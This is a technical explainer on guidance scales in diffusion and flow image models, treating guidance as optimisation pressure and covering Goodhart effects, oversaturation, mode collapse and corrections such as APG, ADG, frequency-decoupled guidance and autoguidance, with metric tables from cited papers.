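# Guidance scale as optimization pressure, and Goodhart effects at high guidance

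## What is a guidance scale, and why call it optimization pressure?

A guidance scale is a number that sets how strongly a sampling procedure pulls a generative model's output toward a goal, such as a text prompt, an object class or a high score from a reward model. These are mostly diffusion models and the closely related flow models, which produce images, video, audio, molecules and robot plans. Guidance acts during sampling and does not change the model's weights, so a user can choose a different scale for each sample. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the most common form, classifier-free guidance, as a standard component of current systems. According to the survey, ordinary samples often match the request poorly, so practitioners set the scale higher than probability theory alone would suggest.

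### From noise to a sample

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, one takes a clean example x₀, mixes it with Gaussian noise ε, and has a network predict the noise from the mixture. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, write the mixture as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon ,$$

where ᾱₜ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise level t rises. A network that predicts the noise well has also learned the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. The two differ only by a factor:

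$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) \approx -\,\hat\epsilon(x_t,t)\,/\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

For images, the score is the direction in pixel space in which a small change to all the pixels at once raises the noisy image's probability fastest.

Sampling runs the process backwards from pure noise. At every step, the noise prediction implies a guess at the finished sample. Dieleman (2023) explains in *The geometry of diffusion guidance* that this guess is an average over the clean images that could lie behind the current noisy one. At the start, that average is close to the mean of the whole dataset, so it looks blurry. The sampler takes a small step toward it, adds a little fresh noise in some variants, and runs the network again. The guess sharpens as the noise falls. Because each step's output is the next step's input, small changes from guidance can lead to a very different image over many steps.

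A flow model learns a velocity for every point and time, and the sampler follows that velocity from noise at t = 0 to a finished sample at t = 1. *On the Guidance of Flow Matching* (2025) shows that, when the path between noise and data is Gaussian, guidance terms from diffusion also work for flow models if multiplied by a time-dependent factor. That factor is (1 − t)/t on the common straight-line path, where the noisy sample is (1 − t) times noise plus t times data. Formulas in terms of scores therefore cover both diffusion and flow models.

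### Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance

Let y be the request, for instance the class "fox". Bayes' rule splits the log-probability of an image given the request into log p(x), log p(y|x) and a constant. Gradients follow the same split, so the score for "images of foxes" is the score for "images" plus the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for "fox". Classifier guidance puts a multiplier w on the second term:

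$$\text{guided score} = \nabla \log p_t(x_t) + w\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

The guide here is a classifier, a separate network that must work on noisy images. At w = 0 it has no influence. At w = 1 the sum is, by Bayes' rule, the score of the conditional distribution p(x|y). Above 1 the formula counts the classifier's evidence more than once, as if the density were proportional to p(x) p(y|x)^w. Suppose the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.9 and another 0.3. Guidance favours the first by a factor of 3 at w = 1 and by a factor of 81 at w = 4.

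Classifier-free guidance (CFG) drops the separate classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without the condition, by hiding the condition at random during training. The sampler then runs the network both ways at each step and combines the predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon_w = \hat\epsilon(x_t) + w\,\bigl(\hat\epsilon(x_t,y) - \hat\epsilon(x_t)\bigr).$$

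By Bayes' rule again, the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores is the gradient of an implied classifier, so the term in parentheses takes the place of the classifier. The sampler uses the unconditional prediction at w = 0, the conditional one at w = 1, and a blend of the two in between. Above 1, the formula extrapolates past the conditional prediction, away from the unconditional one. If the unconditional and conditional predictions of a pixel's final brightness are 0.5 and 0.6, then w = 4 gives 0.9 and w = 6 gives 1.1, which is brighter than white on a scale from 0 to 1.

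Ho and Salimans caution that the difference between the two predictions need not be the gradient of any classifier, or of any function, because the predictions come from an unconstrained network. The objective that sampling optimizes is therefore harder to identify with CFG than with a classifier or a reward model.

Papers also count the scale from different starting points. In the original CFG paper, Ho and Salimans start from the conditional model and write the combination as (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one. Their 0 is plain conditional sampling, and their 3 is the same setting as 4 in the formula above. Later work mostly starts from the unconditional model, including Zhao and Schwing (2026) in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance from a Classifier-Centric Perspective*. From here on, w follows this second convention, so w = 1 means the plain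 conditional prediction, and scales from the original CFG paper need 1 added to them. The symbols vary too. Maleki and Pourmoazemi write the CFG scale as λ, which Ho and Salimans use for the log signal-to-noise ratio and other authors use for the weight on a reward.

The base distribution, meaning what the generative model produces without guidance, is also ambiguous. For a classifier attached to an unconditional model, it is the output at w = 0. For a text-to-image model that already takes the prompt as an input, w = 1 is the more natural baseline, and *CFG-Zero* (2025), a paper on CFG for flow models, explicitly treats w = 1 as no guidance. Any claim about how far guidance has moved the output depends on which baseline the paper uses.

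Some of the guidance above w = 1 is probably not extra pull toward the request. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) reports that the network's predictions vary less than real data do, and that guidance restores the missing variance. A rule that picks the scale by matching the two variances recovers, without tuning, the hand-picked scales of eleven widely used models for images, video, audio, motion and world generation. On this account, part of a typical CFG scale corrects a defect in the model, and only the guidance beyond that correction would count as pressure in the sense below.

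### The tilted distribution

The case for the word "pressure" is cleanest when the goal is a reward, a function r(x) that assigns a number to each finished sample. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, state what reward guidance sets out to sample. It is the tilted distribution, the base distribution p reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$p_\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)},$$

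where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Classifier guidance fits the same mould, with log p(y|x) as the reward and w as λ. To see the tilt at work, take a model that gives 10% of its images a reward of 1 and the rest a reward of 0. Tilting with λ = 1 raises the share of rewarded images to 23%. With λ = 3 it is 69%, and with λ = 6 it is 98%. Among the rewarded images nothing changes, and the ones that were common before remain the common ones.

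The same distribution solves an optimization problem that involves the KL divergence. KL(q‖p) measures how far a distribution q has moved from a reference p, and is defined as the average under q of log(q/p). It is zero only when the two are identical, and its unit is the nat with natural logarithms or the bit with base-2 logarithms. For example, keeping only a tenth of a model's output gives a KL divergence of log 10 from the original distribution, which is about 2.3 nats or 3.3 bits.

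Now let someone choose any distribution q they like, with the aim of making the average reward high while paying for distance from the base distribution:

$$\text{maximize}\quad \mathbb{E}_{q}\,r(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Taking the logarithm of the tilted distribution gives log p(x) + λr(x) − log Z. Substituting that into KL(q‖p_λ) and rearranging turns the objective into

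$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\Bigl(\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\lambda)\Bigr).$$

Z does not depend on q, so we only need to minimize the last term, which reaches its minimum of zero at q = p_λ. Dandapanthula and Boffi reach the same result with a Lagrange multiplier, as does *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) for language models. In that setting, the problem is known as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the penalty weight β is 1/λ. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the solution as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward providing the evidence.

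The quantity 1/λ is thus the penalty, in units of reward, for each nat of movement away from the base distribution. When λ is small, the penalty is large and the output stays near what the model would have produced anyway. As λ grows, the penalty shrinks, and a sampler that follows the formula accepts less and less probable samples for smaller and smaller gains in reward. The average reward never falls as λ increases, because its rate of change with λ equals the variance of the reward under the tilted distribution, which is never negative. λ works as a pressure in the sense that it sets how strongly the process optimizes the objective, whether or not the objective is a good one.

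A value of λ means little without its reward, because doubling the reward and halving λ leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. At a noisy intermediate step, exact reward guidance follows the gradient of the logarithm of the average of exp(λr) over the finished samples that could still emerge. Some papers also multiply this whole gradient by a second factor, γ. The two factors are interchangeable only at the last step, when just one finished sample remains possible. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) varied γ from 2 to 12 while holding λ at 30 for ImageReward, a model of human preferences about images. The extra factor improved performance to some extent, though it may also have amplified a bias in the guidance. From here on, λ always means the weight inside the exponential.

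All of this describes the target, which real samplers may not hit. As Zhao and Schwing point out, CFG is already known to miss it when w > 1.

### The return target

Planners and policies that learn from recorded behaviour often have a different control, the return target. This is the return, or total reward along a trajectory, that a user specifies in advance. The simplest version comes from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*. Their network reads a sequence of states, actions and returns still to be earned, and predicts the next action. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just received from the target. In one small demonstration, they trained the network only on random walks over a graph, with a penalty of 1 for every step spent away from the goal node, and obtained shortest paths by conditioning on the highest possible return.

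In this design, raising the target from 50 to 80 replaces the conditional distribution of trajectories that earn 50 with that of trajectories that earn 80. This changes the request but doesn't multiply it. Raising a guidance scale instead gives the same request more weight.

The Decision Diffuser (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022, *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*) is a planner that uses CFG to generate a sequence of future states. The user sets a target return between 0 and 1, with 1 requesting the best behaviour. A separate guidance scale multiplies the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions. Ajay, Du and colleagues added guidance because their data contained a lot of mediocre behaviour, which conditioning on return alone did not filter out. The two settings can work against each other. With the target at 0.5, a higher guidance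 scale should in principle favour plans that are clearly typical of a 0.5 return over plans with higher returns.

A return target can still exert pressure. If only one in a thousand recorded trajectories earned the requested total, requesting it is enough to move the output far from the base distribution. If the target is higher than every recorded return, the network has no examples of that input.

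### Proxies and Goodhart effects

A proxy is a measurable objective that someone optimizes in place of the true one. For example, a classifier's confidence is a proxy for "looks like a fox", and a preference model's rating is a proxy for "people would like this picture". A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing the proxy makes it agree less with the true objective. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for control purposes.

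The severity of the loss varies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tails of the discrepancy between the goal and the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, of which the extremal kind is closest to high guidance. In this kind, optimization pushes outcomes out of the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated, often with little warning.

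Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, defined "optimisation pressure" as e^(−α), where α is the strength of a regularizer that restrains the policy. The coefficient 1/λ plays a role much like that of α. However, their regularizers reward or impose randomness in the choice of actions, so the implicit baseline is a policy that acts at random, whereas guidance starts from a trained generative model. They increased the pressure on imperfect proxies in small simulated worlds and measured the return on the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, that return ended below an earlier peak, so the effect is common but not guaranteed when a proxy is flawed.

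A reward for blue images illustrates the problem. Suppose the reward is an image's average blue value minus its average red and green values, and the prompt asks for an artist at work by candlelight. At low λ, the easiest way to raise the score is to move toward scenes that are already fairly probable under the base model, such as the same room at dusk, so the picture takes on a blue tint. But a plain blue rectangle scores highest, and as λ rises, the penalty for producing something so improbable shrinks. When Dandapanthula and Boffi applied this reward to the image model FLUX.1, ordinary guidance produced a flat blue image with the artist or the candles gone. With the same reward, a corrected version that weakens the guidance while the image is still mostly noise produced a very blue room with the artist still in it and the candles still warm in color.

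## What happens to images as the guidance scale rises?

Images change more gradually when the guide is a classifier or a text prompt than under the reward for blue. The first papers on guidance measured this change with four metrics, all computed from the internal features of an image-recognition network. The Inception Score (IS) is high when the network confidently assigns each image to a class and the set covers many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the distance between the feature distributions of generated and real images, so lower is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region that real images occupy. Recall is the share of real images that fall in the region that generated images occupy.

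### The first sweeps

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) tested classifier guidance on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. At 256×256 pixels, they compared no guidance with classifier scales of 1 and 10, both for an unconditional model and for one that already received the class as an input.

| Model | Classifier scale | FID | IS | Precision | Recall |
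|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Class-conditional | none | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Class-conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Class-conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the class-conditional model, the scale measures only what guidance adds to the conditional prediction, so in theory a scale of 1 corresponds to w = 2 and a scale of 10 to w = 11. A scale of 1 more than halves FID, but a scale of 10 reverses most of that improvement. IS and precision keep rising as the scale increases, while recall falls by half.

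For the unconditional model, however, a scale of 1, the value Bayes' rule prescribes, gave a worse FID than no guidance at all. Dhariwal and Nichol noticed that at this scale the classifier assigned the intended classes a probability of around 50%, but the images did not look like those classes. At a scale of 10, the probability was close to 100% and the images matched. High scales were therefore first used to correct guidance that was too weak in practice.

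Ho and Salimans ran a finer sweep with CFG. These are their results at 128×128 pixels with 256 sampling steps, after adding 1 to their scales:

| w | FID | IS |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.27 | 82.45 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106.12 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158.47 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 207.98 |
| 2.0 | 7.86 | 297.98 |
| 3.0 | 15.93 | 377.37 |
| 5.0 | 21.53 | 421.03 |

FID was best at w = 1.3, and by w = 2 it was worse than without guidance. IS was still rising at w = 5, the highest scale they tried. They describe FID as decreasing over this range, but it increases in their tables. At 64×64 pixels, FID was best at a lower scale, w = 1.1. They noted that samples at w = 4 had saturated colours.

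The best scale also depends on the sampler. *Acceleration of Diffusion Language Model through Discrete Average Generator* (2026) sweeps w from 1.5 to 5 for a generator that needs only 4 or 8 steps per ImageNet image. FID was best at w = 3 with 4 steps and at w = 1.5 with 8 steps. The extra steps already improve individual images, so less guidance is needed. Precision rose and recall fell with every increase in w at both step counts.

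### Three meanings of fidelity

"Fidelity" can mean that individual images look real, that a set of images stays varied, or that the set matches the data. These properties fail at different guidance scales.

Variety goes first. In Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional runs, recall had already dropped from 0.63 to 0.52 at the scale with the best FID.

The match to the data improves until the loss of variety outweighs the gain in image quality, and then it worsens. The turning point depends on the features used to measure the match. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, tuned the CFG scale for EDM2-XXL, a large ImageNet model. The best value was w = 1.2 by ordinary FID but w = 1.7 with features from a newer network, DINOv2. Neither value is obviously right. *Greedy Growing Enables High-Resolution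 Pixel-Based Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that FID does not correlate particularly well with human perception, and tries newer feature-based distances for choosing the scale.

The quality of individual images declines last, at least by the standard metric, since precision was still rising at Dhariwal and Nichol's scale of 10. But images can be visibly damaged without a drop in precision. In *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, Song and Lai (2025) sampled from SiT-XL, another ImageNet model, at guidance scales from 3 to 10. Precision rose from 0.75 to 0.81, while average colour saturation rose from 0.36 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 and recall fell from 0.71 to 0.44.

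Text-to-image models usually run at higher scales than these. Here the common practice is to weigh FID against the CLIP score, a rating of how well an image matches its prompt. Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Angle Domain Guidance*, also recorded ImageReward, the model of human preferences mentioned earlier. Their CFG results for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model, rise and then fall on every measure:

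| w | CLIP score | ImageReward | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.711 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 0.318 | 0.835 | 16.9 |
| 6 | 0.317 | 0.586 | 17.1 |
| 10 | 0.304 | −0.142 | 17.7 |
| 15 | 0.290 | −0.659 | 20.3 |

Each of these images took only 10 network evaluations, which probably makes high scales look worse than they would with a slower sampler. Song and Lai used 20 steps with the same model family. Between w = 10 and w = 15, their CLIP score, which measures how well images match the prompt, was still rising, while FID, which measures distance from real photographs, worsened from 33.6 to 45.4. Not every preference model would give the same result as ImageReward, since some rate saturated images highly.

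The guidance scale at which harm begins therefore depends on the true objective. If the goal is to reproduce the data distribution faithfully, CFG on ImageNet starts to do harm somewhere between w = 1.1 and w = 2. The scale can go considerably higher before it does harm if the goal is one good picture for one prompt.

### Saturation as a gain in contrast

Write D_c for the network's guess at the finished image with the prompt, D_u for its guess without the prompt, and ΔD for the difference D_c − D_u. The CFG formula then becomes

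$$D_w = D_c + (w-1)\,\Delta D .$$

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2025), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, split ΔD into two parts. One is parallel to D_c, meaning that it is a multiple of the same image, and the other is orthogonal to it. Adding only the parallel part multiplies every value in the image by the same factor:

$$1 + (w-1)\,\frac{\|\Delta D_{\parallel}\|}{\|D_c\|}.$$

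The double bars stand for the norm, the square root of the sum of squared values. When the factor exceeds 1, it increases contrast by pushing values toward the ends of their range. This happens only if the parallel part points the same way as D_c, which is guaranteed when the norm of D_c is at least as large as that of D_u.

Take an image with two pixels, on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, and let D_c = (0.6, 0.2) and D_u = (0.5, 0.1). The difference (0.1, 0.1) splits into a part parallel to D_c, (0.12, 0.04), and a part orthogonal to it, (−0.02, 0.06). At w = 5, adding only the parallel part turns D_c into (1.08, 0.36), which is 1.8 times the original and makes the first pixel brighter than white. Adding only the orthogonal part gives (0.52, 0.44), which changes the picture but stays inside the range. Because the next step starts from an image with more contrast, the excess contrast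 can build up.

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber then sampled with each part separately. The parallel part alone increased saturation but hardly changed quality compared with the unguided image, while the orthogonal part alone improved quality without oversaturation.

Saharia and colleagues introduced an older correction, dynamic thresholding, in 2022 for the text-to-image model Imagen. When a guess falls too far outside the valid range, the sampler clips the most extreme values and scales the rest back into range. This reduces saturation, which fits the contrast account. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, whose own method competes with dynamic thresholding, say the resulting images tend to lack detail. They add that the technique does not carry over directly to latent diffusion models, because it assumes pixel values between −1 and 1. Latent models such as Stable Diffusion instead denoise a compressed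 representation, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

Their correction, adaptive projected guidance (APG), shrinks the parallel part, caps the norm of ΔD and partly subtracts the average of earlier updates. On EDM2-S, a smaller version of EDM2-XXL, APG lowered saturation from 0.46 to 0.33 at w = 4. FID fell from 10.42 to 6.49, recall rose from 0.48 to 0.62, and precision stayed at 0.85. On the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL at w = 15, saturation fell from 0.28 to 0.18, but variety barely improved, with recall rising from 0.49 to 0.50. FID fell only from 26.29 to 25.35.

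These totals do not isolate the effect of the parallel part, because capping the norm also improves FID and recall. A smaller but more informative finding is that the projection has little effect unless it acts on the predicted final image rather than the predicted noise. We would expect this if the problem is contrast, since only the predicted image looks like a picture.

### Growing norms in latent space

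Jin and colleagues gave 100 prompts to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and measured the norm of the final latents before decoding. As the guidance scale w rose, the average norm grew and the decoded images became more saturated.

They explain the growth with a model in which every class is a round Gaussian cloud. The unconditional guess is a weighted average over all the clouds, so moving away from it tends to carry a sample outward. For a class on the outer surface of the arrangement, they prove that a CFG sample always ends further out than a plain conditional sample from the same starting noise. The proof does not cover classes in the interior.

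Their correction, angle-domain guidance (ADG), turns the conditional guess away from the unconditional one instead of extrapolating. The turn is w − 1 times the angle between the two guesses, up to a limit of 60 degrees, and the new guess can have at most √2 times the norm of the conditional one. At w = 15, ADG reached an ImageReward of 0.940 and a CLIP score of 0.324, while CFG had fallen to −0.659 and 0.290. Even with the best choice of w, CFG only reached 0.843 and 0.318, so ADG's advantage doesn't come just from applying less guidance at the same nominal scale, and some of the harm at high scales is avoidable.

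ADG's lead is less impressive in other comparisons. At its best scale, APG nearly matched ADG on ImageReward (0.966 against 0.970) and had a slightly better FID. On the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 25 evaluations per image and w = 8, ADG scored 0.467 on ImageReward against CFG's 0.399, and the two had the same FID.

Two variants of ADG suggest that a growing norm is not the only way strong guidance damages images. When Jin and colleagues normalized the guess as well, the results at w = 8 barely changed. When they removed the 60-degree limit, ImageReward fell from 0.970 to −0.782 and FID rose from 16.7 to 28.6. The √2 bound follows from the formula with or without that limit, so the guesses were pointing in the wrong direction rather than growing too large.

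### Accumulation in low frequencies

An image's low frequencies carry its layout, broad shapes and overall colours, while its high frequencies carry edges and texture. Two papers from June 2025 trace saturation to the low frequencies.

Sadat, Vontobel and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales*, split the guidance signal into two frequency bands and gave each its own scale. Raising only the low-frequency scale reduced recall, worsened FID and caused most of the oversaturation. Raising only the high-frequency scale improved precision and left recall about the same. Their correction, frequency-decoupled guidance (FDG), therefore keeps the low-frequency scale small and the high-frequency scale large. On EDM2-S at typical scales, FDG cut FID from 9.77 to 5.44 and raised recall from 0.52 to 0.68, but precision fell from 0.85 to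 0.83. FID again improved much less on Stable Diffusion XL, from 25.23 to 24.60.

Low-band guidance damages images, but it also accounted for most of their alignment with the prompts, though the high band helped. Turning down the low band therefore weakens alignment, and high-frequency guidance has to make up the difference.

Song and Lai first deleted the high-frequency part of the network's predictions at every step, and the images still oversaturated. They then proposed that the oversaturation comes from low-frequency regions that change little from step to step. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.5 and receives a push of +0.01, multiplied by w, at each of 20 steps. It ends at 0.7 with w = 1 and at 1.5 with w = 5. Pushes that alternate between positive and negative would largely cancel at any scale. Consistent with this, setting the slow-changing regions to zero reduced oversaturation in their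 example images, while setting the fast-changing regions to zero did not and sometimes ruined the image.

Their correction, LF-CFG, halves the guidance in slow-changing low-frequency regions. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 at w = 15, it lowered saturation from 0.48 to 0.44 and FID from 45.35 to 33.86, slightly better than APG on both measures. For ordinary CFG on Stable Diffusion XL at w = 15, Song and Lai report an FID of 113, while Sadat, Hilliges and Weber report 26, so the numbers are mainly useful for comparisons within one paper.

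The explanation also has a problem. Song and Lai estimate that the version of LF-CFG that works best counts about two-thirds of all locations as slow-changing. When they restricted it to the slowest regions, which was their original definition, saturation on Stable Diffusion 3 at w = 10 stayed at 0.44, the same as with ordinary CFG, and FID got worse. This test doesn't isolate the choice of regions, because their rule ties the strength of the correction to the same threshold. Still, weaker low-frequency guidance in general would account for most of LF-CFG's success, with no special role for regions that barely change.

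### Guidance at middle noise levels only

One can also change when guidance acts, rather than the guidance signal itself. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues applied CFG only over a range of noise levels in the middle of sampling and used the plain conditional prediction elsewhere. They tuned the range and w together, then compared the result with ordinary CFG at its own best scale. This is fairer than using the same w for both, because guidance over fewer steps has a smaller total effect.

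| Model | Best FID, CFG throughout | Best FID, limited interval |
|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 (w = 1.4) | 1.68 (w = 2.1) |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 (w = 1.2) | 1.40 (w = 2.0) |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 (w = 1.5) | 2.40 (w = 2.5) |

The result for EDM2-XXL was a record at the time and required guidance at only 6 of the 32 steps. In measurements with DINOv2 features, most of the improvement came from higher recall, and precision changed little.

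Most of the harm came from guidance at high noise levels, where the coarse composition takes shape. Strong guidance there led the samples toward a handful of "template images" per prompt. At low noise levels, guidance made little difference. Switching guidance on or off at one step at a time consistently underestimated the harm, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues concluded that it builds up over several consecutive steps.

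The loss of variety also appears in a one-dimensional experiment with exact denoisers, where errors in a trained network cannot be the cause. At w = 6, guidance pushed the sampling paths far outside the distribution early on, and one of the two peaks of the conditional distribution almost disappeared. Turning guidance off at high noise restored the peak. Part of the loss therefore comes from CFG itself, which provably does not sample from the distribution that its formula suggests.

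It is less clear whether a limited interval also fixes oversaturation. With Stable Diffusion XL, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that colours and composition stayed the same as w rose. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber report that the method still has problems with oversaturation at higher scales, and they combine it with APG.

### Do the explanations compete?

The parallel push, the growth in the norm and the excess in low frequencies are mostly the same excess described in different terms. A push parallel to the guess increases its norm, and in ordinary images most of the norm comes from the low frequencies. A correction that weakens one of the three therefore usually weakens the others.

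Sadat, Vontobel and colleagues measured the strength of the guidance signal in each frequency band during sampling. The low-frequency part dominated at the start and shrank, while the high-frequency part grew. The best guidance interval from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues begins roughly where the two are equal, so skipping the early steps indirectly cuts low-frequency guidance. It also discards the useful high-frequency guidance from those steps. On Stable Diffusion XL, FDG scored 0.595 on ImageReward, against 0.437 for the limited interval.

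The accounts overlap only partly. APG reduced saturation on Stable Diffusion XL without restoring variety, so excess contrast cannot fully explain why images become alike. ADG without its limit failed even though the norm of each guess stayed bounded. Telling the accounts apart would require varying their proposed causes independently, for example by removing only the high-frequency share of the parallel part and checking whether saturation persists.

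These corrections suggest that much of the visible damage comes from a flawed sampler rather than a flawed objective. They change how the sampler applies the guidance signal, without changing the prompt or retraining the model, and several beat ordinary CFG even when CFG runs at its best scale.

### Mode collapse and its limit

Loss of variety has had its own line of theory. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, start from the observation that unconditional samples are much poorer than conditional ones. They model the unconditional distribution as a single Gaussian with centre μ̄ and covariance Σ. The images for one prompt form several clusters around it, with centres μ_k, shares π_k and the same covariance, and all the centres are equally far from μ̄. For this case they derive the exact distribution that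 deterministic CFG sampling produces:

$$p_w(x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Bigl(-\frac{w-1}{2w}\,\|z(x)\|^2\Bigr)\;\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N\bigl(x;\ \bar\mu + w(\mu_k-\bar\mu),\ w\Sigma\bigr).$$

Here z(x) is the starting noise from which the guided sampler arrives at x, with its norm measured relative to Σ. The sum describes exaggeration, since CFG multiplies each cluster's difference from the unconditional average by w. The exponential describes collapse, since it favours images that the sampler reaches from starting noise close to zero. The two factors arise because the guided flow samples a stretched set of clusters correctly only if it starts from noise with w times the usual variance. Actual samplers start from ordinary noise, so too many samples land near the centre.

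The collapse has a limit. The coefficient (w − 1)/(2w) rises from 0 at w = 1 to 0.25 at w = 2 and always stays below 0.5. This isn't enough to prove the limit, because z(x) also changes with w, so Pfrommer and colleagues derived separate bounds. They show that the exponential factor never becomes narrower than a Gaussian with the covariance of a single cluster. The exaggeration has no such limit, because the centres in the sum move outward in proportion to w. In this model, images under very strong guidance keep some variety but move further from the data as w rises.

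They tested the prediction on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model. They chose prompts whose images split almost evenly between two versions at w = 1, such as a subject facing left or right, and generated images from the same 512 starting noises at each scale. A vision-language model sorted the images by version. The version predicted to become more common was the one in the image generated from zero noise. For some prompts, zero noise produced images full of artifacts, so they removed only the coarse part of the noise. As predicted, the version in the resulting image became more common as w rose. The other version still appeared at high scales.

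This supports the direction of the collapse well but the limit only loosely, since a share that stays below 100% at the tested scales might still rise at higher ones. The theory also assumes a perfectly trained network and equal covariances, and Pfrommer and colleagues themselves call the second assumption unrealistic. A limit on concentration also does not guarantee that every kind of image survives. In the one-dimensional example from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, which has a different unconditional distribution, a whole peak nearly vanished at w = 6.

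### Autoguidance

CFG improves images and reduces their variety at the same time, partly because the sampler moves away from the unconditional prediction. That prediction differs from the conditional one because it lacks the prompt and comes from a poorer model of the data, and extrapolation amplifies both differences.

*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras et al., 2024) introduced autoguidance, which replaces the unconditional prediction with one from a degraded version of the main model. Both models receive the same class or prompt, so the difference between their predictions mainly reflects the gap in quality between the models. Extrapolating along that difference improves image quality with less pressure toward the most typical examples of the class.

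The frequency measurements from Sadat, Vontobel and colleagues are consistent with this. The autoguidance signal has strong high-frequency components at every step, whereas low frequencies dominate the CFG signal in most of the early steps. This probably explains why Karras and colleagues found autoguidance useful at all noise levels. However, the separation is unlikely to be complete. The analysis by Pfrommer and colleagues still holds when a cruder model replaces the unconditional one, so it also covers autoguidance and predicts some exaggeration and concentration there.

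## Does guidance sample the distribution it is meant to sample?

Guidance generally does not sample the distribution it is meant to sample, and the mismatch can damage samples even when the objective is exactly right. The corrections to CFG were already evidence of this, since they improved images without changing the prompt. The mismatch is clearer in simple cases where we can calculate the correct output.

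### Two classes that never overlap

Suppose one class fills the interval from 1 to 2 and the other fills the interval from −2 to −1. For any finished sample x, the probability p(y|x) of the first class is either 1 or 0. Raising it to any positive power w doesn't change it, so the tilted distribution, proportional to p(x) p(y|x)^w, is always the distribution of the first class.

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove in *What does guidance do?* that CFG does not sample the distribution it is meant to sample, even with exact scores. In a one-dimensional example with two classes, the samples concentrate near 2, the edge of the requested class farthest from the other class, as the guidance scale w grows. Every point in the requested class satisfies the request equally well, so a flaw in the objective cannot explain this concentration.

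The cause is that guidance acts on noisy samples, and noise makes the classes overlap. For a noisy sample x_t, the probability of the class is an average of p(y|x₀) over the finished samples x₀ that could lie behind it. CFG takes the gradient of the logarithm of that average and multiplies it by w. An exact sampler would have to apply the power first and average afterwards:

$$\text{CFG: } w\,\nabla\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(y|x_0)\,\big|\,x_t\bigr] \qquad\quad \text{exact: } \nabla\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(y|x_0)^w\,\big|\,x_t\bigr].$$

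The exact term and the CFG term agree at w = 1. When p(y|x₀) is always 0 or 1, the exact term does not change with w, while the CFG term grows in proportion to w.

At a noise level where x_t is half of x₀ plus noise with variance 0.75, the first class lies between 0.5 and 1 before the noise is added. If both classes are uniform and equally common, a noisy sample at 0.75 has a 19% chance of coming from the wrong class. The conditional guess at the finished sample is 1.5, and the unconditional guess is about 0.55 lower because it mixes in the other class. At w = 11, CFG moves the guess to 1.5 + 10 × 0.55 = 7, although no finished sample lies above 2. Even for a noisy sample at 2, the guided guess is 2.15, slightly outside the class.

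The sample therefore overshoots the class while the noise level is still high. The extra push fades once the probability of the wrong class falls to roughly 1/w, and the sample starts to drift back. By the time it reaches the outer edge of the class, sampling is nearly over, so it stops there.

Guided samples can move farther out when the classes have unbounded support. For two overlapping Gaussians centred on 1 and −1, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that strongly guided samples end up at a distance of order √w. The exact tilted distribution also moves outward, but only roughly as log w.

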